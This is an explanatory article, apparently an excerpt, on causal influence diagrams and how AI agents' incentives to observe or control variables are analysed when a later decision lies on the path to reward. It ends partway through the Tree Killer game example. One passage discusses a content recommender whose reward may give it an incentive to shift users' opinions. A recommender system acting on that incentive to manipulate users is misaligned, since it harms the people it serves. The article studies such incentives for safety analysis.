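# Causal paths from a decision to a reward that pass through a later decision

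## Decisions, rewards and the paths between them

A decision can lead to a reward in two ways. It can affect the world without involving a later decision, as when a gardener waters a lawn and the grass grows. It can also change what someone decides later, with the reward depending on that later decision. For example, a driver who signals benefits only from what other drivers do when they see the signal. The later decider can be another person, a machine, or the same agent at a later time.

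Influence diagrams are a standard graphical tool for studying both routes. Decision analysts have used them since the 1970s, mostly to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict what a reward-maximising system would gain from influencing. The resulting theory is simple for problems with a single decision, but difficulties arise when a second decision lies between the first one and the reward.

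### Reading an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables of three types. Chance nodes (ovals) stand for things that nobody in the model chooses, decision nodes (rectangles) for choices, and utility nodes (diamonds) for rewards. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable depends on the one at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the decider knows the value at the tail when choosing.

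A small example comes from *Decision Networks*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Someone is about to go out and must decide whether to take an umbrella. They can see the forecast but not the weather itself. The arrows run from Weather to Forecast, from Forecast to Umbrella (the information link), and from both Weather and Umbrella to the reward. Rain has probability 0.3. The reward is 100 for leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day, 20 for carrying it on a dry day, 70 for carrying it in the rain and 0 for getting wet. The forecast is decent but imperfect: on rainy days, for instance, it reads "rainy" 60% of the time and "sunny" 15% of the time. Working through the textbook's probabilities gives this:

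| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Chance of rain given it | Expected reward, take | Expected reward, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 0.08 | 24.2 | 91.6 |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 0.35 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Rainy | 0.25 | 0.72 | 56 | 28 |

The best plan is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is "rainy", which gives an expected reward of 77. Without the forecast, the best plan is to always leave the umbrella at home, which gives 70. The difference of 7 is the forecast's value of information, which is the increase in the best attainable expected reward when the decider can observe the forecast.

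The diagram has no probability table for the umbrella. The decider supplies that part, in the form of a decision rule, which gives the probability of each option for each thing the decider might observe. With three forecasts and two options there are $2^3 = 8$ rules that involve no randomising. An agent with several decisions needs one rule for each, and the collection is its policy. Once every decision has a rule, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model:

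$$P_\pi(\text{all variables}) = \prod_{X} P(x \mid \text{parents of } X)\;\prod_{D} \pi_D(d \mid \text{observations at } D)$$

where $X$ runs over the chance and utility nodes and $D$ over the decisions. The expected reward of a policy is the average of the reward under this distribution, and an optimal policy makes that average as large as possible.

For questions about incentives, the arrows must also represent causation, not just correlation. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when it is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. But laying healthy new turf doesn't affect the sprinkler, so the probability that it is on remains 0.5. The observed frequencies fit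 an arrow in either direction, but only the arrow from sprinkler to grass gives the right answer about interventions. A causal influence diagram is one whose arrows all correctly represent the effects of interventions.

### What can carry information: d-separation

Some facts about a decision problem follow from the arrows in its diagram alone. The main tool for finding them is d-separation, which tests whether two variables must be independent once the values of certain others are known.

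Take any path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and a set $Z$ of variables with known values. The set blocks the path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$, and $W$ is in $Z$;
- the path contains a collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$, and neither $W$ nor any descendant of $W$ is in $Z$.

If $Z$ blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $Z$. The collider clause is needed because two unrelated causes of the same event become informative about each other once the event is known. For example, if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

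Now suppose the person with the umbrella also notices whether the newspaper has arrived. Everitt, Fox and colleagues use this detail in a similar example about watering a lawn, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. An observation can't help if it is d-separated from the reward, given the decision and the other observations. The path Forecast ← Weather → Reward is open because it forks at Weather, which nobody observes, so the forecast may be useful. The newspaper has two paths to the reward. Newspaper → Umbrella → Reward is blocked because it is a chain through the decision, which is known. On Newspaper → Umbrella ← Forecast ← Weather → Reward, knowing the decision opens the collider at Umbrella, but knowing the forecast blocks the path at Forecast. Both paths are blocked, so the newspaper can't help, whatever the probabilities are.

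An open path is a weaker finding than a blocked one, because it means only that the observation is worth having under some set of probabilities. The same asymmetry holds for control.

### What a single decision has reason to control

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and who cares about the students' test results. Attendance affects the results, and both the lecturer's decision and illness affect attendance. The decision can therefore change the results by changing attendance. The lecturer would also be glad to control illness if that were possible, but the choice of lecture format doesn't affect anyone's health.

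Everitt and colleagues name this combination of able and willing an instrumental control incentive. Their definition uses a counterfactual. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy, $X$ the variable in question (attendance, say) and $U$ the reward. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ for the reward if $X$ took that value while the actual decision, with all its other effects, stayed as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some alternative $d$ and in some situation the decider might face, every optimal policy satisfies

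$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{observations}].$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues put the same idea more concretely. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the reward, the agent has a reason to influence $X$.

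In a diagram with one decision, $X$ can carry an instrumental control incentive if and only if it lies on a directed path from the decision to a reward, $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$, including at its end. To see that the path is necessary, suppose it is missing. If no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d$ is just $X$. If none leads from $X$ to $U$, changing $X$ does not affect $U$. Either way, the two expectations above are equal. To show that a path is sufficient, we can take any diagram that has one, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to zero. The optimal decision is then 1 and earns a reward of 1. Forcing $X$ to the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the reward to 0.

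The second half shows only that the incentive is present for some choice of numbers, which may be quite different from those in the actual problem. If students learn exactly as much from a recording as in the room, the lecturer has no reason to care about attendance, even though the diagram still contains the path. So the path is necessary for the incentive but doesn't guarantee it. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. The definition leaves out side effects too. If a decision shifts a variable a great deal under every optimal policy but the shift contributes nothing to the reward, there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable.

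Whether a variable can carry an incentive also depends on what the modeller counts as the agent, even when the physical system is the same. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a program that estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and the reward from the environment is its utility, the next state of the environment lies on a path to the reward and can carry an incentive. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, and that estimate is its utility, the next state is not on a path to the utility and is a side effect.

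### A second decision on the path

The textbook with the umbrella problem also has a problem with two decisions. An agent hears a report that people are leaving a building. It can first check for smoke, which reduces the reward by 20, and then decide whether to call the fire department, which reduces it by 200. Failing to call when there is a fire reduces it by 5,000. One path goes straight from the decision to check to the reward, because checking reduces the reward by 20 whatever happens next. This is a decision-free path. Another path goes through a later decision, from checking to seeing smoke, then to the call, and then to the reward. Checking is worthwhile only if this second path is worth more than 20. The path is worth nothing if the agent will call regardless of what it sees.

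A stripped-down case makes the dependence exact. Let $D$ be a decision with options 0 and 1. A later decision $D'$, also 0 or 1, observes $D$. The first decider's reward is whatever the later decision turns out to be: $R = d'$. The diagram is a single line, $D \to D' \to R$. Write $\pi'(1 \mid d)$ for the probability that the later decision is 1 after an observed $d$. Choosing 1 instead of 0 at the first decision then gains

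$$\Delta = \pi'(1 \mid 1) - \pi'(1 \mid 0).$$

Only the later decision's rule appears on the right-hand side, and an influence diagram leaves exactly that blank.

Suppose $D'$ is a fixed device that copies its input. Then $\pi'(1 \mid 1) = 1$ and $\pi'(1 \mid 0) = 0$, so $\Delta = 1$ and the first decider should choose 1.

If the same agent instead takes both decisions and optimises both, it can choose 1 at $D'$ whatever it did before, because its reward there is $d'$. Now $\Delta = 0$ and $D$ need not matter. $D$ does matter under the plan "choose 1, then copy", which also earns 1 and is therefore also optimal. But the definition of the incentive requires a difference under every optimal policy, so one optimal policy without a difference is enough to rule the incentive out. Copying is optimal in this plan only because the first choice is always 1. An agent that reached $D'$ after choosing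 0 would choose 1 rather than copy.

A different agent could instead take $D'$, with its own reward of 1 when $d' = d$ and 0 otherwise. This agent copies $d$ to get the reward, so $\Delta = 1$ and the first decider again has a reason to choose 1.

The path $D \to D' \to R$ is present in all three versions, but the first decision matters in only two of them. Whether the first decision matters depends on what the later decision observes, whose reward it serves, and whether its rule adapts.

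The effect depends first on observation. Without the information link from $D$ to $D'$, no directed path leads from $D$ to $R$. The agent that wants to match then has to guess, and the first decider's choice can't affect its own reward. Observation can also be partial. If the copying device reads $D$ correctly only three times in four, $\Delta$ falls from 1 to $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

The agent that chooses 1 regardless and the agent that copies both see $D$ and both optimise, but they differ in whose reward the later decision serves. If the second agent instead gained from a mismatch, it would do the opposite of what it sees, so the first decider should choose 0.

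That change also distinguishes the matching agent from the copying device. The two behave identically until the problem changes, but then the device goes on copying while the agent adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by this kind of adaptation. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts going left. Kenton and colleagues call such a change a pre-policy intervention, because it comes before the agent settles on its rule. A post-policy intervention comes afterwards, when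 the agent can no longer adjust. For example, if the cheese is moved once without warning, the mouse goes right as usual.

Whether a rule adapts can depend on the time span considered. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't change its behaviour if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, most systems that learn from reward follow a fixed rule after training, but retraining them in a changed environment changes the rule. A later decision by a trained system may therefore count as fixed over an afternoon and as adaptive over a development cycle, and the earlier decider's incentive can differ between the two time spans.

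A graphical test called s-reachability, which Kenton and colleagues take from Koller and Milch, shows whether one decision's rule matters when choosing another's. To test whether the rule at $D'$ matters for $D$, we give $D'$ an imaginary extra parent that represents a change in its rule. The rule matters if that parent is not d-separated from the first decider's rewards downstream of $D$, given $D$ and its observations. In the example, the path Extra → $D'$ → $R$ is unblocked, so the later rule matters to the earlier decision. The reverse test, for the matching agent, puts the extra parent on $D$. Every path from there to the matching reward runs through $D$, which the matching agent observes, so the earlier rule is irrelevant to it. It can work out its best reply to each $d$ without modelling how the first decider chooses. If it could not observe $D$, the path would be open and it would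 need such a model.

### Reducing two decisions to one

People often try to fit larger problems into the single-decision theory because it is convenient. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways of doing so.

One approach is to fix the rules of all decisions except the one under study, which turns the others into chance nodes. This is correct for the copying device. For an optimising agent, the answer depends on which rule the modeller fixes, and requiring that rule to be optimal doesn't always determine the answer. In the version where one agent makes both decisions, the later rules "always 1" and "copy" are each part of an optimal plan, but "always 1" gives $\Delta = 0$ and "copy" gives $\Delta = 1$. Requiring the later rule to be optimal after every possible observation removes that ambiguity.

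A worse problem is that incentives are about hypothetical changes, and real deciders respond to changes. Suppose the matching agent's policy is fixed at "copy" and its reward then flips. The first decider's best choice in this fixed model is still 1, but 1 would now earn nothing because the real matching agent would stop copying. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention an adversary who grows more cautious on learning that its opponent is better informed. Extra information can never hurt the opponent if the adversary's policy is held fixed, but it sometimes does when the adversary reacts.

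The other simplification merges all the decisions into a single choice of a complete policy. In the two-decision example, a policy consists of a first choice and one of four rules for the second (always 0, always 1, copy, invert), which makes eight policies. Four of them earn the full reward: "always 1" after either first choice, 1 followed by "copy", and 0 followed by "invert". Everitt, Carey and colleagues regard this kind of model as adequate for choosing a policy in a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent acting step by step in a changing environment. For a single agent, it gives the correct optimal reward, and it also shows correctly that the agent needs $d' = 1$ but does not need any particular $d$. However, it assigns incentives only to the policy as a whole. In the fire problem, a merged model can show that the best policy uses smoke, but it cannot attribute that incentive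 to the decision to check or to the decision to call.

The two decisions can't be merged when they belong to different agents, because there is no single reward for the merged decision to maximise. If we choose the pair $(D, D')$ to maximise the first agent's reward, "always 1" is an optimal rule for the later decision, but the matching agent would never follow that rule after a 0.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the single-decision criterion is safe when nothing apart from the decision adapts to the change under consideration. This condition clearly fails in actor-critic learning, for example, where one component chooses actions and another learns to score them. It can also fail where the diagram shows only one decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed a content recommender whose reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. No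 path to the reward runs through the user's changed opinions, so by the criterion the recommender has no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the click predictor came from. If its designers fitted it to past behaviour, including that of users swayed by earlier recommendations, then people's reactions to recommendations have shaped the reward, and a recommender trained on it will adapt to those reactions. The original proposal requires the predictor to exclude such effects, but an ordinary influence diagram looks the same whether or not the designers achieved this.

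## One agent passing information to its own later decision

Suppose the person with the umbrella sees the forecast in the morning, leaves a note, and decides in the afternoon whether to take the umbrella. The note doesn't change the weather, so it can affect the reward only through the afternoon decision. If the forecast is still on the screen in the afternoon, seeing it in the morning adds no value, because the person can use it directly when deciding. If the forecast has disappeared by then, writing "take it" on the note only after a "rainy" forecast preserves the forecast's full value of 7.

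In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) asked when the arrows of a diagram are enough to tell whether an observation can be useful. In their main example, a decision $D$ observes $X$ and can affect the reward only through a later decision $D'$ by the same agent. For some choices of probabilities and rewards, observing $X$ at $D$ is useful to the agent even though $D'$ can observe $X$ too.

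### Two maxima

With several decisions, the value of information is a difference between two best plans. Let $\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}$ be the decision problem with the information link from $X$ to $D$, and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ the same problem without it. The value of $X$ for $D$ is

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}}[U] \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}}[U],$$

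where $U$ is the total reward. An observation with a positive value is called material.

Each maximum is taken over complete policies, so when the agent can no longer observe $X$ at $D$, it can also change its rule at $D'$. The new rule may make up for some or all of the loss. In the version of the umbrella problem where the forecast stays on the screen, it makes up for all of the loss, because an agent that had been following its own notes can read the screen instead.

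### Sufficient recall

The version of the note problem without the forecast on the screen is also harder to solve. With the forecast on the screen, the person can work out the best afternoon decision without thinking about the morning. Without it, they need to know what the note means, which depends on the rule they used to write it. For example, "Take it" is good advice only if their rule was to write it after a "rainy" forecast rather than a "sunny" one.

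Sufficient recall (or solubility) is the condition that this problem doesn't arise. It requires an order $D^1, \dots, D^n$ of the decisions in which each one can be optimised without knowing the rules used at the ones before it. As in the test for s-reachability, we give every decision $D^i$ an imaginary extra parent, $\Pi^i$. The diagram has sufficient recall if, for every $i$,

$$\{\Pi^1, \dots, \Pi^{i-1}\} \;\perp\; \boldsymbol{U}(D^i) \;\mid\; D^i \text{ and its observations},$$

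where $\perp$ means "is d-separated from" and $\boldsymbol{U}(D^i)$ is the set of rewards downstream of $D^i$.

The test fails when the forecast has disappeared, because the afternoon decision observes the note, which is a collider, and this opens the path Rule → Note ← Forecast ← Weather → Reward. If the forecast is still visible, observing it blocks that path and the test succeeds.

An agent that remembers all its earlier decisions and observations always has sufficient recall, but an agent can also have sufficient recall if it forgets only things that no longer matter. Carey gives an example with two rewards in which the second decision can affect only the second reward. By then the agent has forgotten what it observed at the first decision, but this does no harm because that observation carries no further information about the second reward.

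Sufficient recall makes backward induction possible. The agent can find the best rule for the last decision, hold it fixed, and then do the same for each earlier decision, working back to the first.

### Removing links that cannot help

The test that ruled out the newspaper in the umbrella problem also works with several decisions, one information link at a time. A link $X \to D$ is nonrequisite if

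$$X \;\perp\; \boldsymbol{U}(D) \;\mid\; D \text{ and its other observations}.$$

Otherwise it is requisite. Deleting a nonrequisite link leaves the best attainable reward unchanged.

One pass over the diagram isn't enough, because deleting one link can make another nonrequisite. The note shows how this happens. With the forecast on the screen all day, the diagram has these information links:

- Forecast → Note
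- Forecast → Umbrella
- Note → Umbrella

At first the link from Forecast to Note is requisite, because the note has a directed path to the reward through the umbrella decision and the forecast is informative about the weather. But the link from Note to Umbrella is nonrequisite, since a person who can see the forecast learns nothing more about the weather from a note based on it. After we delete that link, the note has no path to the reward, so the link from Forecast to Note becomes nonrequisite. We delete it too, which leaves only the link from Forecast to Umbrella.

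The diagram that remains when no more links can be removed is called the minimal d-reduction. It is the same whatever order the links are removed in. It also leaves fewer decision rules to consider. With three forecasts and two possible notes, the afternoon decision has $2^6 = 64$ deterministic rules, and removing the note as an input reduces that to $2^3 = 8$.

### Earlier attempts at a complete test

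Ron Howard introduced the value of information in 1966. Much of the later work on influence diagrams assumed that agents forget nothing. Under that assumption, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon in 1998 and Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 found graphical tests for observations that an agent can ignore. Nilsson and Lauritzen dropped the assumption in 2000. In their limited-memory diagrams, an agent remembers an earlier observation only if an arrow runs from it to the current decision. Nilsson and Lauritzen also introduced a method that removes links step by step, and proved that in diagrams with sufficient recall it removes only observations with zero value.

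A sound procedure may still keep links that it could have removed. If the procedure is also complete, then for every link it keeps, some choice of probabilities and rewards gives the observation positive value. Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove a completeness result for problems with several decisions, but van Merwijk and colleagues identify two faults. The criterion conditions on all the observations at $D$, including the one being tested, and the proof assumes that an observation has value whenever it is d-connected to the reward.

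An observation can be informative about the reward without being useful to the agent. Suppose the reward is $x + d$, where $x$ is a coin flip and the agent's decision $d$ is 0 or 1. Observing the coin helps the agent predict the reward, but $d = 1$ is best either way. A completeness proof therefore has to construct a problem in which the observation changes what the agent should do.

### Why the one-decision proof fails

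Everitt and colleagues gave such a construction for a single decision, as did Lee and Bareinboim independently. It needs a control path, which is a directed path from the decision to a reward, and an info path, which connects the observation to the same reward and stays open given the decision's other observations. In the simplest case, $X$ is a fair coin, the info path is $X \to U$, and the reward is 1 if $d = x$ and 0 otherwise. An agent earns 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't.

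If the info path contains a collider, the construction encodes the answer so that the agent needs a second observation to decode it. Let $F$ and $Q$ be independent fair coins, coded as 0 and 1. The agent observes $X = F$ and $O = F \oplus Q$, which is 0 when the coins agree and 1 when they differ. The reward is 1 if $d = Q$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees both $X$ and $O$ can recover $Q$, because $X \oplus O = F \oplus F \oplus Q = Q$. If it sees only $O$, it has to guess, and its expected reward is 0.5. Observing $X$ therefore adds 0.5 to the expected reward, even though $X$ alone gives no information about $Q$.

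The control path can also contain a second decision, $D'$, whose value $d'$ is the one that reaches the reward. If the reward is 1 when $d' = x$, which is the natural choice, $D$'s observation of $X$ has zero value because $D'$ also observes $X$. The intended solution is for $D$ to copy $X$ and for $D'$ to pass on the copy, but the policy $d = 0$, $d' = x$ earns the full reward without using $X$ at $D$.

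That failure doesn't prove that $X$ is worthless to $D$ in every problem with these arrows. Every information link in the diagram, including $X \to D$, is requisite, so the step-by-step removal can't delete anything. To settle the matter, we need either a better construction or a stronger argument that no construction exists.

### The repair, worked in full

A better construction exists. It gives $D'$ something to learn that $X$ can't provide, and lets $D$ choose what that is.

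Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) describe the same example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* and list what the agent observes when it makes the later decision. Here is the problem in the notation used so far.

1. $X$ is a fair coin with values 0 and 1. $D$ observes it.
2. $D$ chooses $d$, also 0 or 1, and a variable $V$ copies it.
3. $Q'$ consists of two further fair coins, $q_0$ and $q_1$, which the agent can't see directly.
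4. $X'$ reveals one of them: $q_0$ if $V = 0$, and $q_1$ if $V = 1$.
5. $D'$ observes $X$, $V$ and the revealed coin $X'$. It reports a pair $(i, j)$, which amounts to the claim "coin $i$ has the value $j$".

The reward has two terms:

$$U = \mathbf{1}[\,j = q_i\,] + \mathbf{1}[\,i = x\,].$$

The first pays 1 if the claim is true. The second pays 1 if the claim is about the coin whose number is $x$.

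This diagram has sufficient recall because observations block both routes along which the rule at $D$ could matter to $D'$. Observing $X$ blocks $D \leftarrow X \to U$, and observing $V$ blocks $D \to V \to X' \leftarrow Q' \to U$.

If $D$ observes $X$, the agent can earn 2 every time. Say $x = 1$ and the hidden coins are $q_0 = 0$ and $q_1 = 1$. The agent chooses $d = 1$, which reveals $q_1$, and then reports $(1, 1)$. This claim is true and about the right coin, so the agent earns 2. No policy can earn more, because each term is at most 1.

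Without the link from $X$ to $D$, the agent has to choose which coin to reveal before it knows which one it will need. Whatever it does at $D$, the revealed coin is the right one only half the time. The expected reward then depends on the rule at $D'$:

| Rule at $D'$ | Right coin revealed | Wrong coin revealed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the revealed coin | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always report on coin $x$, guessing its value if it is hidden | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

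In the bottom row, when the wrong coin is revealed, the agent still earns the second term for certain and guesses right half the time. No policy does better, because the agent can be certain its claim is true only if it reports the revealed coin, which gives up the second term. The best value without the link is therefore 1.75, and the value of information is $2 - 1.75 = 0.25$. Van Merwijk and colleagues needed only to show that the value of information is positive, so they state that the best value without the link is below 2 and don't compute it.

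The table also shows a gap in their informal explanation. They solve for $D'$ first and conclude that it should report the coin it was shown, because only then is the claim sure to be correct. That is the best reply when $D$ has revealed the right coin, but after a wrong one the agent does better by guessing (1.5 against 1). Their conclusion still holds, because a reward of 2 requires both terms to be certain, which is possible only if $d = x$. But the size of the incentive depends on whether the agent can adapt its later rule. If $D'$ were a fixed device that reported whatever it was shown, seeing $X$ at $D$ would be worth 0.5. It is worth half as much to an agent that can adapt.

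The value of 0.25 is also specific to this example. If $X$ is a string of $k$ coins and $Q'$ contains $2^k$ coins, a blind choice at $D$ reveals the right coin in $Q'$ with probability $2^{-k}$. The same calculation then gives a value of $\tfrac{1}{2} - 2^{-(k+1)}$, which approaches 0.5 as $k$ grows.

It also matters that $D'$ can see $X$. If it couldn't, the agent could still earn 2 by observing $X$ at $D$, since at $D'$ it could then infer $X$ from $V$. If neither decision observed $X$, the best value would be 1.5, because the agent could no longer make sure its later guess was about the right coin. Observing $X$ at $D$ is therefore worth 0.5 in this version. But this version lacks sufficient recall, because the agent at $D'$ needs to know which rule it used at $D$. If that rule was $d = 1 - x$, for example, the agent should report on the coin it was *not* shown.

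### From two decisions to many

The repair needed two sets of paths, which van Merwijk and colleagues call systems. Each system belongs to one information link and contains a control path, an info path and, for every collider on the info path, a shortest directed path that lets the decision observe something about that collider.

For the link $X \to D$, the info path is $X \to U$ and the control path runs from $D$ through $V$ and $D'$ to $U$. Because this control path includes another information link, $V \to D'$, the agent might not pass anything on at $D'$. That link therefore has its own system, with an info path through the hidden coins $Q'$ and a control path $D' \to U$. The reward term for true claims comes from this second system and gives the agent a reason to carry the value of $V$ forward.

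If the second system's paths went through a third decision, the information link into that decision would need a system too, and so on. The result is a tree whose root is the link we want to test. Each system has one branch for every information link that its paths cross. The process ends because, in a diagram with sufficient recall, the decisions in the branches come later than the decision they branch from.

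The construction then gives each system its own problem and adds up the rewards. The proof works backwards from the last decision, which has to pass on what it observes to earn its term in the sum. Given that it does, the decision before it has to do the same. This continues back to the root, where $D$ has to reproduce $X$ and can do so only by observing it.

Paths from different systems may share a variable, and an agent could then use information from one problem to solve another. To prevent this, the proof makes a separate copy of each variable for each role it plays in the tree, then removes arrows that the tree doesn't use, except information links. In this expanded diagram, the systems can't share information in ways that would invalidate the argument. The proof then combines the copies back into the original variables, so that one variable can hold several values. The mapping between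 the two diagrams, called an ID homomorphism, preserves the information available at each decision. An observation with positive value in the expanded diagram therefore has positive value in the original.

### The theorem and its limits

Together with the soundness result of Nilsson and Lauritzen, this gives the theorem. In a diagram with sufficient recall, the minimal d-reduction keeps an information link $X \to D$ from a chance node $X$ if and only if $X$ has positive value for $D$ under some choice of probabilities and rewards. To test an observation that the agent doesn't currently have, we can add its link and apply the same test, as long as the enlarged diagram also has sufficient recall. PyCID, an open-source program for influence diagrams, implements the procedure, and van Merwijk and colleagues apply it to a robot that takes orders from a person.

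The theorem covers observations of chance events but not an agent's memory of its own past decisions. When a link represents such a memory, the removal procedure can leave it in place even if it is useless. The smallest example has the arrows $D \to D' \to U$ and $D \to U$. The link $D \to D'$ is requisite because $D$ affects the reward directly and so is informative about it. Yet remembering $D$ never helps the agent. Suppose the reward is 1 when the two choices match. The agent can plan in advance to choose 1 both times, so it doesn't need to remember $D$ when it chooses $D'$.

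This relies on the agent carrying out its plan without error. If it might make an error, that error is a chance event between the decision and its result. Observing the result could then be valuable, and the theorem would cover this case.

### When the agent has forgotten something that matters

The theorem also requires sufficient recall, which excludes the most natural case of passing information along. When the forecast disappears before the afternoon, the note is useful because it records something the later decision can't see. Carey and colleagues study the same arrangement with a fair coin. The first decision sees the coin, the later decision sees only the first decision, and the reward is 1 if the later choice matches the coin. An agent earns 1 if its first decision copies the coin and its later decision copies the first. If the later decision can't see the first, the agent earns 0.5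 on average. The existing graphical tests didn't apply to this diagram, either because it lacks sufficient recall or because it fails one of their other conditions.

The strongest available test for such diagrams comes from Lee and Bareinboim, who published it in 2020. It is sound, and it can also identify past decisions that the agent may safely forget. Nobody has shown whether it is complete. Carey and colleagues prove part of what a completeness proof would need. Their theorem says that every observation in a diagram, whether of a chance event or of a past decision, is material in some problem if three conditions hold throughout the diagram:

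- Every decision has a directed path to the reward.
- Every observation remains d-connected to the reward, given the decision that uses it and that decision's other observations.
- For every decision and each of its observations, the decision's imaginary extra parent remains d-connected to the reward when we condition on all the decisions and observations in the diagram except the observation under test. If that observation is itself a past decision, we also leave out whatever it alone observed.

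The last condition has a further clause for past decisions. Under a deterministic policy, a decision is known once everything it observed is known, so the clause adds every such decision to the conditioning set, including any that observed nothing. In the example $D \to D' \to U$ with $D \to U$, the clause adds $D$, which blocks the connection, so the theorem rightly doesn't apply. In the coin example, the first decision depends on a coin that no other decision observes, so the connection stays open. A past decision can be worth remembering when it holds information about a chance event that the agent can no longer observe.

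The proof has to handle a difficulty that doesn't arise with sufficient recall, because an earlier decision may do the computation intended for the later one. Suppose $D$ observes a coin flip $Z$ and $W = Z \oplus B$, where $B$ is a hidden bit. $D'$ observes $Z$ and $D$, and has to output $B$. $D$ is meant to pass on $W$, which $D'$ then decodes using $Z$. But $D$ can compute $B$ itself and pass that on, in which case $D'$ doesn't need $Z$.

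Carey and colleagues prevent this by making the message too small to carry everything $D'$ needs. In their revised problem, $B$ consists of two coins, $W$ reveals the one whose number is $Z$, and $D'$ has to name one of the two coins and its value. $D$ can still send only a 0 or a 1. There are four equally likely combinations of $Z$ and $W$, and each requires a different report to guarantee the reward. One binary message can't distinguish four cases, so $D$ sends the revealed value and $D'$ has to get the coin's number from $Z$. If $D'$ observes $Z$, the agent earns 1. Otherwise, $D'$ can make at most two different reports. Each is certain to be right in one combination, and in the other two combinations $D'$ has at best a 50% chance of being right, so the average reward is at most 0.75. The general proof uses the same idea with strings long enough that the remaining observations can't carry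 them.

Two conditions in the factorisation step of Lee and Bareinboim's test still need to be examined in the same way, as do the other assumptions of their theorem. Carey and colleagues also present diagrams in which they had difficulty showing that an observation can be material. If it can't be, the test is incomplete and a stronger one must exist.

### Incentives to control and to respond

Value of information concerns what an agent would like to know. The 2022 paper left the matching questions about control and response incentives to future work. (A response incentive is present when a variable influences the decision under every optimal policy.) Carey takes up these questions in his 2024 thesis, where he first has to choose which rules to assume the other decisions follow.

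His example is a combination lock with two dials and the code 9–9. One decision sets each dial, and the reward is 1 if the lock opens. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial. If it sets the first dial to 8, the second no longer matters. So the incentive is present under every optimal policy but not under every policy. Carey defines four versions of each incentive, which require it to hold when the other decisions follow:

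- the rules of any policy whatsoever
- the rules of any optimal policy
- the rules of at least one optimal policy
- the rules of at least one policy

Each version implies the next. The single-decision test treats the other decisions as chance nodes, and if it finds no suitable path, none of the four versions can hold. The test is exact for the weakest version, because there the other decision rules can be anything, just like the probabilities of a chance node. It can rule out the two versions that mention optimal policies but cannot show that they are possible, and the thesis gives no complete criterion for them.

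When the forecast is on the screen all day, the single-decision test can't rule out an incentive for the morning self to control the afternoon choice, because the path Note → Umbrella → Reward exists. But the incentive is absent under any optimal policy in which the afternoon self reads the screen and ignores the note. Removing nonrequisite links before looking for paths deletes the link from the note to the umbrella decision, which shows that at least one optimal policy has no such incentive.

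A similar requirement applies to intentions. According to Carey and colleagues, an agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to obtain an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to the outcome, and each of the agent's later decisions on that path benefits from the observation just before it on the path. If the agent would do equally well at a later decision without that observation, it can't be manipulating the variable for the sake of that path.

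## Influencing what another player will choose

When another player makes the later decision, an earlier decision can also work by changing what is best for that player, whose response may defeat its purpose. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced a diagram for such problems and explained it with a story about a poisoned tree.

### The Tree Killer

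Alice is thinking of building a patio behind her house. The patio would be worth more to her with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks it. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can hire a tree doctor to make it less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor has come but unable to observe the tree's health directly.

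A multi-agent influence diagram has the same nodes and arrows as an ordinary one, except that each decision and each reward belongs to a particular player. Here Poison and Patio are Alice's decisions, and Doctor is Bob's. The arrows are:

- Poison → Sick, Sick → Dead and Doctor → Dead, for what happens to the tree
- Sick → Doctor, for what Bob sees
- Poison → Patio and Doctor → Patio, for what Alice knows when she decides whether to build
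- Poison, Dead and Patio → Alice's reward (the poison costs her something)
- Doctor and Dead → Bob's reward

Five directed paths lead from the poisoning to Alice's reward:

| Path | Later decisions on it |
|---|---|
| Poison → Alice's reward | none |
| Poison → Sick → Dead → Alice's reward | none |
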